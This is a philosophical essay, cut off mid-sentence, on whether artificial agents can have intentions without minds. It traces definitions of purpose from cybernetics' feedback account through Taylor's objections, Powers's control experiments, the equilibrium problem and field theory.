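# Functional Intentionality and Goal-Directed Behaviour in Artificial Agents

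## The question and the terms it depends on

Functional intentionality is the representation or intention that some philosophers ascribe to a system because of what its internal states do, whether or not the system is conscious. The term comes from the philosophy of mind, and lawyers and computer scientists have recently applied it to artificial agents, which are programs and machines that act on their surroundings. The main question is whether such an agent can have intentions without having a mind. People routinely explain one another's behaviour by intentions (she is walking fast because she means to catch the 8.15 train), and they have started to explain software the same way. These explanations of software may sometimes be literally true, or they may only be a convenient way of talking about machinery.

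Two twentieth-century ideas make it seem possible for an artificial agent to have intentions. Under a definition from 1943, behaviour is purposeful when feedback controls it, so any machine that corrects its own course qualifies. Functionalists, whose view became popular in the last third of the century, hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system, so silicon might play that role as well as neurons. The standing objection to both ideas is that a pattern of behaviour is not the same as an intention. This objection is hard to judge because writers use "intentional", "functional" and "mind" in different senses.

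### Three senses of "intentional"

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean aboutness, the property a state has when it represents something. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, point out that a belief can be about icebergs, but icebergs are not about anything. The object of a belief need not exist, since children have beliefs about Santa Claus. The term comes from a Latin verb for aiming or pointing, and Franz Brentano, who revived it in 1874, used it for the way thoughts point at objects, not for planning or acting.

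An intention is narrower than intentionality. It is a state that commits an agent to an action or outcome and guides its conduct. Someone can have an intention to write a book review before opening the book. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, warns that the similarity between the two words is only a source of confusion, since intentions are about things in the same way that beliefs and desires are. A machine could therefore have states about the weather without intending to do anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point against a proposal that language models' words are genuinely about things because the models exploit a mapping between their internal states and the world. Even if the proposal is right, whether the models do the mapping intentionally remains open.

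An example from Elizabeth Anscombe, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, shows how intentions differ from beliefs. A customer shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what goes into the bag. If a list doesn't match the bag, the detective has to correct his list, but the customer has to change what is in the bag. Beliefs are like the detective's list, and desires and intentions are like the customer's.

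To act intentionally is different again, because the phrase describes conduct and not a state. Typing a sentence is an ordinary example, and there the typist also intends to type it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) has a case in which the two come apart. A man earns his wage by pumping water into the cistern of a house. He learns that there is poison in the water and goes on pumping, though he has no wish to harm anyone. On the entry's reading he poisons the household intentionally without intending to poison it. So someone who calls a machine's act intentional has not yet credited the machine with an intention to bring about that result. (Anscombe's own book has a different list of three. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, begins with expressions of intention for the future, intentional action, and intention in acting, all of which concern doing. Aboutness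 is not among them.)

A thing can get its aboutness or its purpose from something else. The needle of a fuel gauge is about the petrol in the tank because people built it and read it that way, and philosophers call this derived intentionality. Speaks defines original intentionality as aboutness that one cannot explain by pointing to something else that already has it. People's thoughts are the usual candidates. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), a paper on language models, draws a similar distinction, calling intentionality "intrinsic" when it belongs to the system itself and does not depend on outside interpretation. The two tests may not always agree. A thermostat in an empty house keeps the room at 20 °C with nobody there to interpret it, but we still have to explain its target by pointing to the person who set the dial. Dennett rejects any sharp line between original and derived intentionality,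 arguing that natural selection produced human aboutness too.

### Roles, behaviour and experience

Functionalism is the theory that psychological states are what they are because of their function. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) explains it with the example of a mousetrap, which is anything that traps or kills mice, whatever its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) uses pain as an example, in an admittedly oversimplified account. Pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, a belief that something is wrong with the body, and a desire to be rid of the state. It also causes wincing or moaning unless some stronger desire prevents this. Whatever state fits that description in a creature is its pain, and in an android that state could be electronic.

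The logical behaviourists of the mid-twentieth century tried to translate talk of the mind into talk of dispositions to behave, so that a toothache became a disposition to moan and rub one's jaw. Critics replied that a belief leads to particular behaviour only in combination with desires and other beliefs. Someone who believes it is going to rain, for example, may leave his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain. Functionalists therefore describe how states affect one another inside a system, not only how the system behaves. Two systems could behave alike for years and still differ in how their internal states interact.

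It is also less than a claim about experience. David Lewis, using a device of Frank Ramsey's, showed how to write a role down with no mental words in it. One collects the generalisations about pain, swaps every name of a mental state for a variable, and asserts that some set of states fits:

∃x ∃y ∃z ∃w (bodily injury tends to cause x, and x tends to produce y, z and w, and x tends to produce wincing or moaning)

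Here x replaces pain, and y, z and w replace the belief, the desire and the anxiety. Nothing in this describes how pain feels, which many philosophers think is the main thing about pain. Beliefs seem easier to define functionally. Anderson (2012), in *Machine Intentionality, the Moral Status of Machines, and the Composition Problem*, reports that most philosophers expect a functional account of aboutness to succeed. He cites Jaegwon Kim, who accepts such an account for beliefs and similar states but doubts that one will work for experience.

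*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that functionalism doesn't settle whether language agents have beliefs and desires until someone specifies the functional role that defines those states. Language agents qualify more or less directly if the role is taken from common sense, but a functionalist who takes it from the detailed psychology of human beings may deny that they have these states because their internal workings are so unlike ours.

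The phrase "functional intentionality" has no settled meaning either. Anderson, who says he borrowed it from Kim, uses it for a family of theories. His sample version is a theory of aboutness, in which a system believes something when one of its states represents that thing and plays the part of a belief. In their law article *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) mean something closer to intention. On their account, AI systems pursue objectives across changing conditions, generate intermediate steps and change strategy when blocked, and none of this depends on subjective experience. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026) aims to measure functional intentionality for the sake of accountability.

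Gervais and Nay's description makes two claims, only one of which is functional in the sense just explained. The first is about an agent's states, that it has internally represented objectives which organise what it does, and the second is about its behaviour, that it persists and adapts. Gervais and Nay treat the behaviour as sufficient for legal purposes, which may suit a court but would not satisfy anyone who thinks an intention is a state.

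### Two readings of "without a mind"

Gervais and Nay also write that AI systems "lack minds in any conventional sense". That could mean that AI systems have no subjective experience, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. It could also mean that they have no mental states at all, not even unconscious beliefs, desires or intentions.

A person can deny that machines have experiences and still grant them many cognitive capacities. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), capacities such as finding one's way in space or working out what others think can in principle exist without consciousness, while most animals are poor at working out what others think and yet plausibly feel things. Denying machines all mental states is a much stronger position, which *Three frameworks for AI mentality* discusses under the heading of "mindless machines". The argument for it is that once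 we can describe a system mechanically or algorithmically, explaining it by beliefs and desires is redundant. The paper argues that such arguments are often too quick, since a system can have correct descriptions at more than one level.

Most philosophers of action hold that intentions are mental states. If they are right, a machine cannot have intentions without having mental states. It would still be an open question whether a machine could have intentions without consciousness. A machine that did would have a mind in a thin sense of the word.

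Some followers of Anscombe, including Michael Thompson, deny that an intention is a mental state. On their theory, to intend to do something is to be already under way towards doing it intentionally, however little progress one has made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention lists some cases that are hard for the theory to explain. For instance, a man walking home intends not to step in front of a car, but it is hard to name the action he is under way with. The theory would also do little to settle whether machines can have intentions. A torpedo is under way towards a ship, but to have an intention it would have to be under way towards doing something intentionally, and whether it can do anything intentionally is the point in dispute.

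### Five test cases

A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom, and it rolls back there if nudged. Gravity, friction and the shape of the bowl fully explain this behaviour.

A thermostat uses negative feedback. It compares the temperature of a room with a setting and switches the heating on or off to close the gap. In a simple model, a metal strip bends with the warmth of the room, so it tracks how things are, like the detective's list. The dial sets how things should be, like the customer's list. When the two disagree, the boiler changes the room, not the dial. Anderson allows that the device carries information about the temperature but not that it believes anything. People can predict it well by saying that it will turn on the heating when it finds the room too cold, and as *Agentic Large Language Models* notes, they need no evidence of an inner life to do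 so.

A homing torpedo steers by the noise of a ship. If the ship turns, the direction of the sound changes and the torpedo's rudder moves in response. A decoy that makes the right noise will draw the torpedo away from the ship.

An agent trained by reward starts out with no useful behaviour. For example, a program that moves a figure through a maze at first does so more or less at random. Each time the figure reaches the exit, the training software issues a number, the reward, and adjusts the program so that the moves that led there become more likely. After many thousands of runs, the figure heads for the exit from most starting points, even though engineers wrote only the rule for giving reward and not the route. The program behaves the same way if they switch the reward off after training, so whatever guides it by then is something that training left inside it.

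A language model is a network that takes in a text and gives a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Developers make one into a chatbot by training it to predict an enormous body of text and code, then training it further on examples of good answers and on human rankings of its answers (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). To make an agent, they put the model in a loop with other software. The model receives a task, such as getting a web server running, and produces a command. The software carries out the command and adds the result, perhaps an error message, to the text. The model then produces another command from the longer text, and the loop repeats until the job is done or the agent gives up. A memory file carries notes from one stretch of work to the next. The model's output thus changes the situation it responds to, as the torpedo's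 rudder does. Millière and Buckner call it a fallacy to infer that a model only predicts text from the fact that it learned by predicting text.

### The argument for machine intentions

The case for saying that some of these systems have intentions runs in four steps.

1. A state is an intention because of its role: it represents an outcome, guides behaviour towards that outcome and settles what the system will do.
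2. One can specify that role without mentioning experience.
3. Some artificial systems have states with that role.
4. So those systems have intentions, whether or not they are conscious.

The conclusion follows only if the role is enough to make a state an intention, and is not merely something all intentions have in common. John Searle disputes that the role is enough, since he holds that a machine could run any program and still have no intentionality of its own.

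The word "settles" distinguishes an intention from a desire. A desire also represents an outcome and pushes towards it, but a person can want a cigarette for years without deciding to smoke one. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) repeats Cohen and Levesque's 1990 definition of intention as "choice with commitment", which draws on planning theories of intention. Something in the torpedo plainly guides it, but it is much less clear whether anything in it amounts to commitment.

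The word "represents" may also presuppose experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) describes a theory on which some aboutness is grounded in experience and all other aboutness derives at least partly from that kind. If the theory is right, a role that includes representing an outcome already involves experience, and the second step fails because the first uses the word "represents". *Before the Choice* (2026), a study of how language models represent future outcomes, holds instead that a computation can represent future consequences without any subjective experience, but it denies that this capacity is sufficient for intentional agency.

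Experiments can partly settle whether any machine has states with the right role. Millière and Buckner say that a state inside a network represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses the information, so that altering the state alters the behaviour to match. A representation must also be capable of being wrong, which they explain by the state's function, meaning what evolution, learning or a designer selected it to do. A small network trained on records of the board game Othello meets the first two conditions. Researchers could read the position on the board from its internal states, and when they changed those states, its next move changed to suit the altered board.

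That is good evidence of something like the detective's list. An intention is harder to test for because it represents an outcome that has not happened yet. A future event cannot cause a present state the way a disc on a board can. An experimenter would have to find the state that represents the outcome, change it, and see whether the agent then pursues a different outcome.

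## Goal-directed behaviour defined by feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) gives the best-known definition of purpose for machines, which makes no reference to inner states. It classifies behaviour by what an outside observer can detect, and argues that some machines are purposeful in the same sense as animals. Rosenblueth was a physiologist, Wiener a mathematician and Bigelow an engineer. Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would use tracking data to calculate where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the predictor was not a success. The seven-page essay that came out of the work helped to found cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and living things.

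The 1943 essay introduced a single scheme covering a thrown object, a torpedo and a human archer, but feedback devices and their comparison with animals were both older. Gary Cziko's *The Engineering of Purpose* traces feedback to a water clock built in the third century BC by Ktesibios of Alexandria, which kept water at a constant level much as the float valve in a toilet cistern does. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, finds that American psychologists and philosophers were likening purposive behaviour to thermostats by 1917.

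### Sorting behaviour from the outside

Rosenblueth and colleagues define behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings. They study it by comparing what goes into the thing with what comes out, and they contrast this with a "functional" method, which studies the thing's inner organisation. The label can mislead modern readers, because their own 1943 method leaves out the interaction of internal states, which is what functionalists in the philosophy of mind care about. Leaving it out lets an observer describe how a torpedo and a cat each close on a target in the same terms, even though the two have almost nothing in common inside.

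The scheme first classifies behaviour by its source of energy. Behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes from elsewhere. The behaviour of a thrown object is passive, and so is that of a soaring bird, which steers using energy that stays in the air around it.

Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and otherwise purposeless, or random. By a goal they mean a final condition, one that leaves the thing in a "definite correlation" with another object or an event, whether in position or in timing. A torpedo's goal, for example, would be contact with a ship.

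"May be interpreted" is an odd phrase in a definition, and Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that it is vague. They defend it with an example from human action. Someone who decides to drink chooses a purpose, getting the glass to the mouth, but doesn't choose the muscle contractions, which follow automatically. They conclude that purpose in voluntary acts is a physiological fact, not a matter of interpretation. They suggest that physiologists had learned so little about voluntary movement by stimulating the brain's motor regions because an electrode triggers the output pathways without triggering a purpose. But such a fact concerns what happens inside a person, which their method excludes, and it doesn't show that anything similar is true of a torpedo. A page later they describe their definition as "operationally largely meaningless" but keep the concept because they consider it useful.

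"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" uses four machines to distinguish purposeful behaviour from behaviour that is not purposeful. Manufacturers design a roulette wheel to have no purpose. A clock serves its owner's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement does not tend towards a final condition. A gun can hit a target, but anyone can also fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not part of how it works. By contrast, the paper calls a torpedo that seeks its target "intrinsically purposeful".

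The next division concerns feedback. In positive feedback, some of a device's output returns and adds to its input, as in certain amplifiers. Negative feedback, as in a thermostat, works to close the gap between the device and its goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological", meaning directed to an end, for purposeful behaviour under negative feedback. Scientists distrusted the word because it seemed to require a future event to cause a present one. Cziko's chapter gives the usual account of how feedback removes this difficulty, which is that the rudder moves because of the present error and not because of the future collision. Rosenblueth and colleagues make the stranger claim that purposefulness is "quite independent of causality". Nahas thinks this most likely means that questions about causes belong to the other method, which involves looking inside the device.

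The essay is unclear about whether purpose needs feedback. It states that "all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back", since some signal from the goal has to direct the behaviour at some time. But it also describes purposeful behaviour without feedback, such as a snake striking at a frog so fast that no signal from its eyes could reach its muscles in time to correct the strike. Nahas suggests that "feedback" changes meaning here, and that a signal from the goal starts the snake's strike but doesn't continue to adjust it. This reading fits the snake, which saw the frog before it moved, but not the essay's other example, a machine that someone has set to run into a light it cannot detect. No signal from the light ever reaches that machine, so any signal that directed its course went to the person who set it.

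The last division in the scheme concerns prediction. An amoeba only follows the source it reacts to, and a bloodhound follows a trail. A cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, which is first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Shooting with a sling or a bow takes a still higher order. The essay speculates that rats and dogs cannot manage the third or fourth order, and that people's capacity for high orders may be part of what sets them apart from other mammals. It explains this difference by the organisation of the nervous system, so at its highest level the scheme refers again to the animal's internal structure.

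### When correction makes the error worse

Feedback can also carry a system away from its goal. Suppose a machine is steering towards a light and its heading is 8 degrees off. At each step it turns back by k times its present error. If the error is e before the step, then after it

new error = e − ke = (1 − k)e

With k = 0.5 the machine corrects half the error each time, so the error falls from 8 degrees to 4, 2 and 1. With k = 2.5 each correction is in the right direction but too big. The machine turns 20 degrees to correct an error of 8 and ends up 12 degrees off on the other side. It then turns back 30 degrees, and the error goes from 8 to −12, 18 and −27.

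The error shrinks whenever k lies between 0 and 2. At k = 1 it vanishes in a single step. Between 1 and 2 the machine overshoots but still settles (with k = 1.5 the errors are 8, −4, 2, −1), and at exactly 2 it swings between 8 and −8 for ever. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, derived the same limits for feedback loops in general. His formula depends on the loop gain, which is the size of the effect that a change in a system's input has on that same input after one trip through the system and its surroundings. The gain is negative when the effect opposes the change. If the output moves only a fraction K of the way to its calculated value at each step, then

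k = K(1 − loop gain)

Powers estimated a loop gain of about −30 for people doing a simple tracking task. At that gain, the loop settles in one step when K is 1/31 but oscillates indefinitely when K is 2/31. A system that strongly opposes disturbances must therefore respond gradually to avoid oscillating.

A patient with a disease of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, may seem normal at rest. But when he is asked to carry a glass of water to his mouth, he moves it in swings that widen as the glass gets closer, until the water spills. Nahas retells Wiener's story of how this tremor came to be compared to a fault in machines. Wiener and Bigelow knew that badly adjusted machines overshoot and oscillate, so Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any illness did the same to voluntary movement. Rosenblueth immediately named this condition, purpose tremor. The essay proposes that the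 cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

This case is the essay's best evidence that its scheme is useful, since a fault in machines led to a hypothesis about the brain. It is evidence that voluntary movement relies on feedback, but it doesn't establish that purpose consists in feedback, because the patient still intends to drink while he is spilling the water.

### Taylor against Rosenblueth and Wiener

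The philosopher Richard Taylor, of Brown University, criticised the definition in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) by taking its wording literally. If behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, then a perfectly still object is behaving when other things move around it. That objection is minor, but two of his other cases, which Nahas recounts, seriously weaken the definition. A roulette wheel with a weight in it comes to rest in a definite position. The hands of a clock that breaks down at midnight on the first of January reach a definite correlation with an event, the New Year. Taken literally, the definition counts both the weighted wheel and the broken clock as purposeful.

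Taylor also objected that people can look for things that do not exist. The essay describes signals coming from the goal, which suggests that the goal is an object in the surroundings, such as a ship or a mouse. But the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had already pointed out that someone can hunt for a pin in a room that has none. The hunt clearly has a purpose, even though there is no pin to send signals.

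Rosenblueth and Wiener replied without Bigelow in the same October issue of Philosophy of Science (1950). They held that an observer must be able to recognise purpose "from the nature of the act" and not from the structure of the thing that acts. Their example was a car following a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls were steering it instead of a driver. The 1943 scheme had treated purposeful behaviour only as a branch of active behaviour, but they now added a class of passive purposeful behaviour for things like a compass needle and the weighted roulette wheel. In effect, they accepted Taylor's conclusion about the wheel but did not see it as a problem for their account.

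The clock case is easier to answer. Rózsahegyi (1969), in *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*, a Hungarian article on the idea of an inner goal in cybernetics, points out that the time at which a clock stops is irrelevant to understanding how it ran until then. A torpedo's target is relevant, because the torpedo's course makes no sense without it. This is a good answer, but it relies on how the torpedo's behaviour depends on its target, and the 1943 definition of a goal mentions only a final condition, not dependence.

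The missing pin is a harder case. Rózsahegyi reports a related problem from the philosopher Israel Scheffler. A final condition cannot send signals during the behaviour that leads to it, because it hasn't happened yet, so the goal would have to be the object that sends them. But Rosenblueth and Wiener had themselves pointed out that one light-sensitive machine may seek light and another avoid it, so two machines can have opposite goals involving the same object. Rózsahegyi concludes that a goal is a relation between the machine and the object, and that the machine's internal structure determines which relation it is.

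Rosenblueth and Wiener had complained that Taylor offered no account of purpose of his own, and in his rejoinder he conceded this and supplied one. An agent behaves purposefully when it desires some future state of affairs, believes that behaving in a certain way will help to bring it about, and behaves in that way. This definition covers the pin example, because people can want a pin and believe there is one under the sofa when there isn't. Taylor did not require the agent to feel the desire or be conscious of the belief. He remarked that a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair.

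Taylor was right that the 1943 definition was too broad and could not account for a goal that doesn't exist. But Rosenblueth and Wiener's distinction between the gun and the torpedo is still worth keeping. Both weapons serve the purposes of the people who make and fire them, so those purposes cannot explain why only the torpedo turns when the ship does. Hans Jonas later objected that this confuses serving a purpose with having one, but even if he is right, the torpedo still differs from the gun. Taylor's own account also does less to exclude machines than he may have supposed. If a belief can be tacit and a desire unfelt, a functionalist can ask whether some state of a machine plays the role of each. Taylor had made purpose a question about internal states, which the 1943 method could not examine, but he had not shown that machines lack the relevant states.

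### Plasticity and persistence

The philosophers Gerd Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, writing mostly in the 1950s and 1960s, tried to repair the definition. They looked for goal-directedness in a pattern across many possible occasions rather than in the final condition of a single run. A system has plasticity if it can reach the same outcome by different routes or from different starting points. It has persistence if it makes up for disturbances. Perry had come close to this idea in 1917. Nahas quotes him as saying that the organism's response varies with its surroundings while the outcome stays constant.

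Sommerhoff's version is the most exact. It requires a system's behaviour to fit what happens in its surroundings, where both depend on an earlier event and would still have fit if that event had been different. Suppose a torpedo follows a ship by the sound of its propellers. When the ship turns to port, the turn changes both the ship's later position and, through the sound, the angle of the torpedo's rudder. The two changes match, so the torpedo still hits. If the ship had turned to starboard, both changes would have been different but would still have matched.

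This replaces "may be interpreted" with a claim about what the system would do if circumstances were different, which an experimenter can check. It rules out Taylor's clock. If someone had set the clock an hour fast in December, it would have broken down with its hands at one o'clock, and nothing in it would have brought them back to twelve. It also resolves the confusion over the snake. A snake can strike from many positions at frogs in many places, so its strikes are plastic, but it can't correct a strike once it has begun, so they aren't persistent. The machine that runs blindly into a light has neither property.

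The weighted roulette wheel is a harder case. It comes to rest in the same position from almost any start and swings back if someone nudges it. A marble in a bowl does the same.

### Disturbing a system to find its goal

Plasticity and persistence are relative to an outcome, and any behaviour has many outcomes. William Powers, who wanted to build a psychology on control theory, devised an experimental test to identify the outcome a system is controlling. The experimenter guesses at a quantity the system may be controlling, works out how far a disturbance would shift it if the system did nothing to oppose the change, and then applies the disturbance. If the quantity barely moves because the system's actions cancel the disturbance, the guess may be right. The experimenter then blocks the system's means of sensing the quantity. If the guess was right, control should fail.

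Powers ran the test on people. Each subject used a stick to move a bar of light up and down a screen, while a computer added a slowly varying random push. The bar's position was always the sum of the stick's effect and the computer's. Practised subjects kept the bar within about 2 per cent of full scale of where they wanted it. Their hand movements were a mirror image of the computer's push, which they could detect only through its effect on the bar.

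He then put four bars on the screen, each with its own random push. The stick moved all four at once, two in one direction and two in the other. The subject picked one bar and held it still. Powers scored each bar by comparing how much it moved with how much it would have moved if the stick and the pushes had been unrelated. A score of zero means no control, and a negative score means that something is steadying the bar. The chosen bar typically scored between −4 and −9, while the others scored close to zero in ten-minute runs. When he covered the chosen bar with cardboard, the subject lost control of it. Covering the other three made no difference.

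Subjects could also control less obvious things, such as the gap between two bars or whether three bars lay in a straight line. Powers counted at least sixteen possibilities. The stick affected all sixteen all the time, so nobody could have inferred the subject's goal from the stick's movements alone, but the disturbances revealed it. This largely answers Taylor's worry that an observer can identify the goal of a lifeless thing only by tacitly assuming some human purpose. An experimenter still has to think of the right quantity to test, but the result doesn't depend on what anyone wants the system to do.

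The experiments also count against the 1943 method of relating output to input. Powers showed that little can be learned about a good feedback system from this relation. In one version, he made the bar respond to the stick according to a cubic formula. The subjects' hand movements then followed the inverse of that formula, although most subjects noticed nothing unusual. Anyone who plotted their movements against the disturbance would have got a neat curve and could easily have mistaken this effect of the apparatus for a law of human behaviour.

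Powers explained his findings by placing the goal inside the system. A control loop has a reference signal, which works like the thermostat's dial. He argues that internal processes set this signal in living things, and he regards "purpose" as another name for it. His subjects could keep the bar in the middle of the screen or somewhere else, and nothing in the equipment determined which. A reference signal also explains the case of the missing pin, because a system can have a setting for a state that never occurs.

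On this view, a system controls what it senses, which may not be what its owner cares about. A thermostat regulates the temperature of its own metal strip, so holding a candle under it turns the heating off, however cold the room gets.

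## Systems that settle without a goal and systems that miss their goal

A marble in a bowl and a damped pendulum, which friction gradually brings to rest, are plastic and persistent, but hardly anyone thinks either has a goal. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau calls the search for a condition that excludes such systems the equilibrium problem.

Excluding every system that tends towards an equilibrium would not work, because some of these systems seem to have goals. Mammals, for example, keep their blood at about 90 per cent water. The kidneys remove water from the blood, the muscles release water into it, and both rates change when the animal drinks or sweats.

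Calling the marble goal-directed also raises problems. Nagel conceded that the term would then apply to nearly every process and so distinguish nothing. Bedau adds that a faulty system would count as directed at whatever wrong state it settled in. People's interest in where a system ends up is also a poor test of whether it has a goal. Undiscovered organisms presumably have goals that interest nobody, and a gambler can care a great deal about where a marble stops without giving the marble a goal.

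### Six attempts to exclude the marble

Nagel thought marbles and pendulums were too simple to be goal-directed. He required the variables that govern a goal-directed system to be independent, meaning that the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. He didn't make clear which variables he meant, so Bedau tries several readings, along with some later proposals.

Suppose that at least two independent variables must govern a goal-directed system. This excludes an ideal marble or pendulum. But if a pendulum's bob hangs from a rubber band, the pendulum's length varies with temperature, which is independent of gravity. If the pendulum hangs from a balloon, the pull of gravity varies slightly as the balloon rises and sinks with the air pressure. Both devices meet the requirement, but neither has a goal. Most real pendulums would meet it too, since factors such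 as air resistance vary independently of gravity.

Gravity is the only force that brings the bob back in both of these pendulums, so the next condition requires two independent restoring forces. A pendulum with a steel bob swinging above a magnet meets this condition, but adding the magnet doesn't give it a goal.

Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated would exclude the magnetic pendulum, because gravity and magnetism do not work together. It would also exclude the kidneys and muscles, which each respond to the concentration of water in the blood but not to each other.

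Another possible condition, that the forces pushing a system off course be independent of those that bring it back, is too strict. It excludes a pendulum, where a bigger push produces a bigger pull back, but it also excludes most systems that do have goals, such as a healthy animal, because persistence consists in matching the correction to the disturbance.

Nagel replied that one should disregard any balance that the system itself produces. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that controls the steam supply to an engine. When the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. The way the machine is built, rather than a law of nature, ties the two together. Bedau answers that the bowl's structure also produces the marble's balance, since nothing brings the marble back if someone shatters the bowl.

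The last proposal is that the causal connection between disturbance and correction must not be simple and direct. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum with a steel bob on a rubber band, hanging from a balloon above an electromagnet. He couples it to a second pendulum and puts the apparatus in a gravity-free chamber. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the temperature of the rubber band. The causal connections are very indirect, but the pendulum still has no goal.

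Neither the bowl nor any of these pendulums contains a sensor that registers how far the marble or bob has moved. Bedau focuses on behavioural definitions, and says only in a note that analogous conclusions apply to definitions that require negative feedback. Tugby takes the opposite view in *Teleology*, arguing that pendulums and balls in bowls are clearly not negative feedback mechanisms, and that requiring feedback therefore excludes them.

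The mathematics alone does not settle this disagreement. Near the bottom of the bowl, the force on the marble is proportional to its distance from the bottom, just as a simple steering machine's correction is proportional to its error:

force on marble = −c × distance from the bottom

turn of machine = −k × error in heading

The difference is in how the correction happens. In a thermostat, sensing and heating are separate, so cutting the wire between the metal strip and the boiler leaves both working. Powers's test for a controlled quantity relies on this kind of separation. When he covered a bar with cardboard, his subjects could no longer control it. The marble has no separate sensor to cover, because the slope that "registers" its position also pushes it back.

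Tugby therefore seems to be right about the marble. Bedau could still build a harder case by giving his pendulum an electric eye to detect the bob and a motor to push it back. But the pendulum would then regulate position as a thermostat regulates temperature, and it would no longer obviously lack a goal.

*The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (2022) excludes the marble in another way. It defines a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor, a state that a system tends towards from a range of starting points but can maintain only while energy or matter flows through it. This definition covers a heated room in winter but not a marble at rest. Unfortunately, it also covers the whirlpool over a plughole, which re-forms after someone puts a hand through it.

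### Whether the missing ingredient is value

Bedau himself argues that the marble has no goal because its behaviour is of no value to anything. A woodpecker benefits from its search for grubs, and people who use a steam engine benefit from its governor, but nobody need benefit when a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. In Bedau's sense, something can be "good for" a beneficiary only if the beneficiary has interests of its own, which don't depend on what anyone else thinks of it. Water is good for a plant in this sense but not for a whirlpool, even though a whirlpool needs water to continue.

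Bedau tests the diagnosis by making the marble useful without changing how it moves. In one case, a creature has an organ like a marble in a bowl, and it stays balanced as long as the marble stays at the bottom. In the other, people put a marble and bowl on a surface to measure how steady the surface is. Bedau argues that the marble now has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system. Since its motion hasn't changed, he concludes that value was at least part of what the original case lacked.

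But besides adding value, both cases put the marble inside a larger feedback system. A creature that uses the marble to keep its balance must sense where the marble is and correct its posture, and someone who measures a surface can then steady it. Bedau replies that a larger system is not enough, since a solar system may be very complicated and still have no goal. But a solar system also has no sensors or corrections, so his reply doesn't show that value, rather than feedback, made the difference.

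A machine that benefits nobody is a better test. Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out in 1950 that a weapon might persistently kill people its designer never meant it to kill. We can imagine a torpedo that, because of a wiring fault, steers towards hospital ships and ignores warships. Bedau has a partial answer, because he allows that a system may have a goal if an appropriate person merely believed or intended its behaviour to be valuable. The designer did intend something valuable, but it was the sinking of warships, so that intention is a poor guide to what this torpedo is doing.

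The case is even harder when the system has no designer. Tugby (2024) notes in *The property of goal-directedness* that, on theories like Nagel's, a system could arguably be goal-directed even if it came about by accident. Bedau would have to say that a ship-chasing device produced by a freak accident in a scrapyard had no goal, even though it would turn when a ship turned, as a torpedo does.

Value is more convincing as an account of functions than of goals. Tugby's example is a coat peg, which has a function because people use it but is too simple to pursue anything. Bedau can accept this because he claims only that some actual, believed or intended value is necessary for having a goal, not that it is sufficient. The device from the scrapyard is a reason to doubt that value is necessary. He could insist that the device only behaves as if it had a goal, but he would need a reason other than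 the marble, since requiring feedback already excludes the marble.

### Field theory

McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, accept that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed, though only to a slight degree. On their field theory, a thing is goal-directed when a larger structure surrounding it guides it. For example, a torpedo moves through the sound field of a ship. Because the field extends along the whole route, the torpedo can start anywhere within it and recover after going off course.

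Their other examples are mostly biological. A dung beetle has to roll its ball in a straight line away from the dung pile before other beetles steal it, and it uses the Milky Way to keep its direction. A sunflower's mechanisms for turning its head contain no information about where the sun is, so that information has to come from the light. The degree of goal-directedness depends on how many nested levels of structure a system has and how many such systems run in parallel. The ball is a uniform object in a single gravitational field, while the beetle has many layers, with further systems for avoiding obstacles, following smells and regulating its body.

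Field theory usefully corrects the idea that a goal lies wholly inside a machine, since a torpedo that steers by sound has nothing to follow in a silent sea. But it treats both gravity acting on a ball and sound acting on a torpedo as guidance, which plays down the difference that a sensor makes. Gravity moves the ball itself, while the sound of a ship is far too weak to move the torpedo and only affects which way the torpedo's own motor drives it. A field also cannot determine a goal by itself, since one machine may seek the same light that another avoids.

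### Goals that a system never reaches

Rosenblueth and colleagues required a signal from the goal, but a missing pin cannot send one. Scheffler developed this objection further. Definitions based on plasticity and persistence identify a goal by the outcome that similar behaviour has reached in the past, but much behaviour fails to reach its goal. In Scheffler's example, which Tugby discusses, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and no mouse comes out. Its behaviour is consistent with waiting for a mouse, but also with waiting for a bird. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals.

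The obvious repair is to define the goal by what would have happened in other circumstances:

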